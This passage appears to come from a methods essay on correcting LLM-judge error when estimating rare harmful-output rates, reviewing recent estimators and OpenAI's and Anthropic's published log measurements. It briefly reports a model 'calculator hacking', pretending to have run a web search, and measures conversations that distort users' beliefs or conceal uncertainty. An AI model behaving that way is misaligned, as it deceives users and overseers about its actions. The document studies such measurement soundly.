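The denominator $q_1-q_0$, known as *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when J is small or differs between the models being compared. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates, and the variance of the correction grows as $1/J^2$.

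Fiedler had two language models judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from a public benchmark. For biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. PPI++, the version of prediction-powered inference that rescales the predictions, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true gap. For mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and their J values did not differ clearly, but the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma significantly behind.

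Comparing releases of a deployed model carries the same risk, but J is a much weaker warning sign when harm is rare. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1% on the old release and 0.15% on the new one, perhaps because the new one writes more violent fiction. J falls only from 0.899 to 0.8985, a change too small for any validation sample to detect. If the developer keeps using the old error rates, the corrected estimate rises from 0.35% to 0.40% although the harmful-output rate has not changed. For rare harms, the developer should estimate the false-positive rate separately for each release and compare it with the measured harm rate.

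Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the precision of the same methods. They prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ is the most efficient estimator when labels are 0 or 1. If a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate labels every transcript in the two-group log, and experts label a uniform sample of 10,000, the paper's formulas give the following results.

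| Estimator | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0.059 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.041 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.037 |
| PPI++ | 0.034 |

The differences between the last three are modest, but prediction-powered inference has the further advantage of correcting the judge's average verdict directly, without estimating recall. The Rogan–Gladen formula requires recall, which can't be estimated from a sample with no harmful transcripts, and about 3% of samples of 1,000 expert-labelled transcripts would have none. Chen and colleagues assume that the expert-labelled transcripts are a uniform random sample. If the developer chooses transcripts with unequal probabilities, the augmented estimator applies the same correction with inverse weights, using the judge's verdict as the prediction.

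Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the harm rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood, but allow each error rate to vary only within a range that the expert labels make plausible. This introduces some bias but lowers the variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they fitted the model separately for different levels of the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels.

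For rare harms, the permitted range may be too wide to be useful. If experts find one false positive among roughly 1,000 harmless transcripts, the method allows a false-positive rate from 0.06% to 0.36%. The upper end exceeds the two-group log's overall harmful-output rate.

### Two published measurements

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates from their own logs. The table shows how each company produced them.

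| | Williams and colleagues (OpenAI) | *Who's in Charge?* (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 1,499,397 conversations with Claude |
| Dates | August 2025 to January 2026 | 12 to 19 December 2025 |
| Selection | Uniform | Random, followed by a screening model that passed 110,233 |
| Inverse weights | None | None |
| Labeller | GPT-5 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
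| Check on the labels | Earlier validation for OpenAI's safety reports, with no error rates in the paper | 350 severity ratings by one person |
| Error bars | One standard error | 95% interval |

Neither company used a score to oversample suspicious conversations, so neither needed inverse weights. Their samples are large enough to make up for the lack of oversampling. The weak points are which conversations they left out and how well they validated the labels.

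### OpenAI's misbehaviour rates

OpenAI's figures describe only part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Readers cannot apply the rates to those groups without further assumptions. The rates also depend on the dates covered. For many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI introduced the next model, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

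In a sample of 200,000 conversations, the rarest categories contain few cases. Unsafe replies about self-harm came to 5.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2. If each conversation contributed one graded reply, that is about ten cases, and the true rate could plausibly be half as high or almost twice as high. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) states that in a sample of 100,000, a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Any reported rate of zero should include a similar detection limit.

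The judge found extremist material in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so it wrongly flags at most about 0.005% of harmless ones. That error rate would be excellent for most purposes, but most of the flagged replies could still be false positives. A test on a few thousand harmless replies could not settle this, but experts could check the roughly 32 flagged replies in the sample of 700,000 if privacy rules permit.

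OpenAI checked its figures another way, by forecasting them. Before inspecting the production results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had the model answer prompts from earlier GPT-5.2 conversations and used the share of bad answers as the forecast. Across three models and 20 categories, forecasts and production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for what the team calls *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2.

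This test measures how well the simulation reproduces production, but it provides little evidence about whether the labels are right. The same judge graded both sets of replies, so its false positives raise both the forecast and the measured rate and can make them agree more closely.

Sheahan and Carroll tested the judge more directly, using old public conversations. When they hid the tested model's reasoning from the judge, the average prediction error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A report should therefore state what the judge was given to read. The ranking of 15 models hardly changed when they replaced the judge with o3, an older OpenAI model. Agreement on a ranking is weaker evidence than agreement on a rate, because a judge that doubled every rate would leave the order the same.

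### Anthropic's disempowerment rates

*Who's in Charge?* measures how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Anthropic's summary of the paper puts the rates of severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These rates cover one week of consumer conversations and count potential harm, whether or not harm was confirmed.

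To save computing costs, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that looked irrelevant. Only 7.35% reached the more capable Opus 4.5. The others had no chance of a full review, and the estimate counts them all as free of severe potential. An audit that excludes every transcript below a score threshold has the same problem.

The team measured the loss by running both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Haiku removed 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe. If it also removed that share of severe cases in the main sample, the rate for beliefs would be 0.086% instead of 0.076%. But Haiku removed 78% of all the user-rated conversations, compared with 93% of the main sample, so the share of moderate or severe cases it removed may also differ.

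A random sample of the removed conversations would have tested this directly. Sending one in 100 of them to Opus would have added about 14,000 reviews, and each severe case found would have had a weight of 100. The sample would probably have contained only one or two such cases, but that would have been enough to rule out a large loss.

Errors in the severity ratings could matter far more than sampling error, which is small. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, so the sampling interval extends about 6% of the rate either way. To validate the ratings, one person rated 50 English conversations on seven scales, with extra cases that a model had predicted to be severe. Opus matched that person's rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

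An error of one severity level can substantially change the estimated rate of a rare category. Opus rated about 1 in 245 conversations moderate for distorted beliefs, five times as many as it rated severe. If one in ten truly moderate conversations received a severe rating, those errors would make up roughly half of the severe rate. Severe conversations rated moderate would offset some of this, but 50 conversations are too few to tell how much. Those 50 also came from user feedback, so their error rates may not apply to ordinary traffic.

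Anthropic also reports that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes entirely from conversations that users chose to rate. Anthropic names changes in who gives feedback as one possible explanation, and inverse weights cannot correct for such changes, as with user reports. The trend is therefore much weaker evidence than the rates from the random sample.

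### What a report should contain

Fiedler recommends that reports state whether they corrected the judge's labels, give the judge's error rates, and explain which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. Reports on score-guided audits need further details, because the precision of these audits depends on the weights. Dobi and colleagues store most of these details for every run, including the versions of the prompt, policy and labelling model.

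The table lists what a report should contain, using the two-group log as an example. Half the budget is allocated uniformly and half by the square-root rule. The example shows the most common kind of result, in which the audit finds no harm in group A.

| Item | Entry for the two-group log |
|---|---|
| Population | All 1,000,000 transcripts in the log at the time of the draw, with the dates and the number deleted or excluded beforehand |
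| Selection rule | Independent draws, with recorded audit probabilities of 0.00099 in group A and 0.0114 in group B |
| Classifier version | The version whose scores set those probabilities |
| Calibration data | The earlier audit labels behind the recalibrated scores, with their dates, their number in each group and the fitting method |
| Floor | 0.00055 |
| Largest weight | About 1,006, so one harmful label adds 0.10 percentage points |
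| Harmful transcripts found | 0 of 984 in group A, 34 of 114 in group B |
| Estimate and interval | 0.30%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 0.8%, combining binomial limits for the two groups |
| Label error | Who or what labelled the transcripts, how many harmful and harmless labels experts re-read, and how many they overturned in each group |

A reader can use these entries to recompute the estimate and test how easily it changes. One "harmful" label in group A, whether correct or not, would have raised the reported rate by a third.
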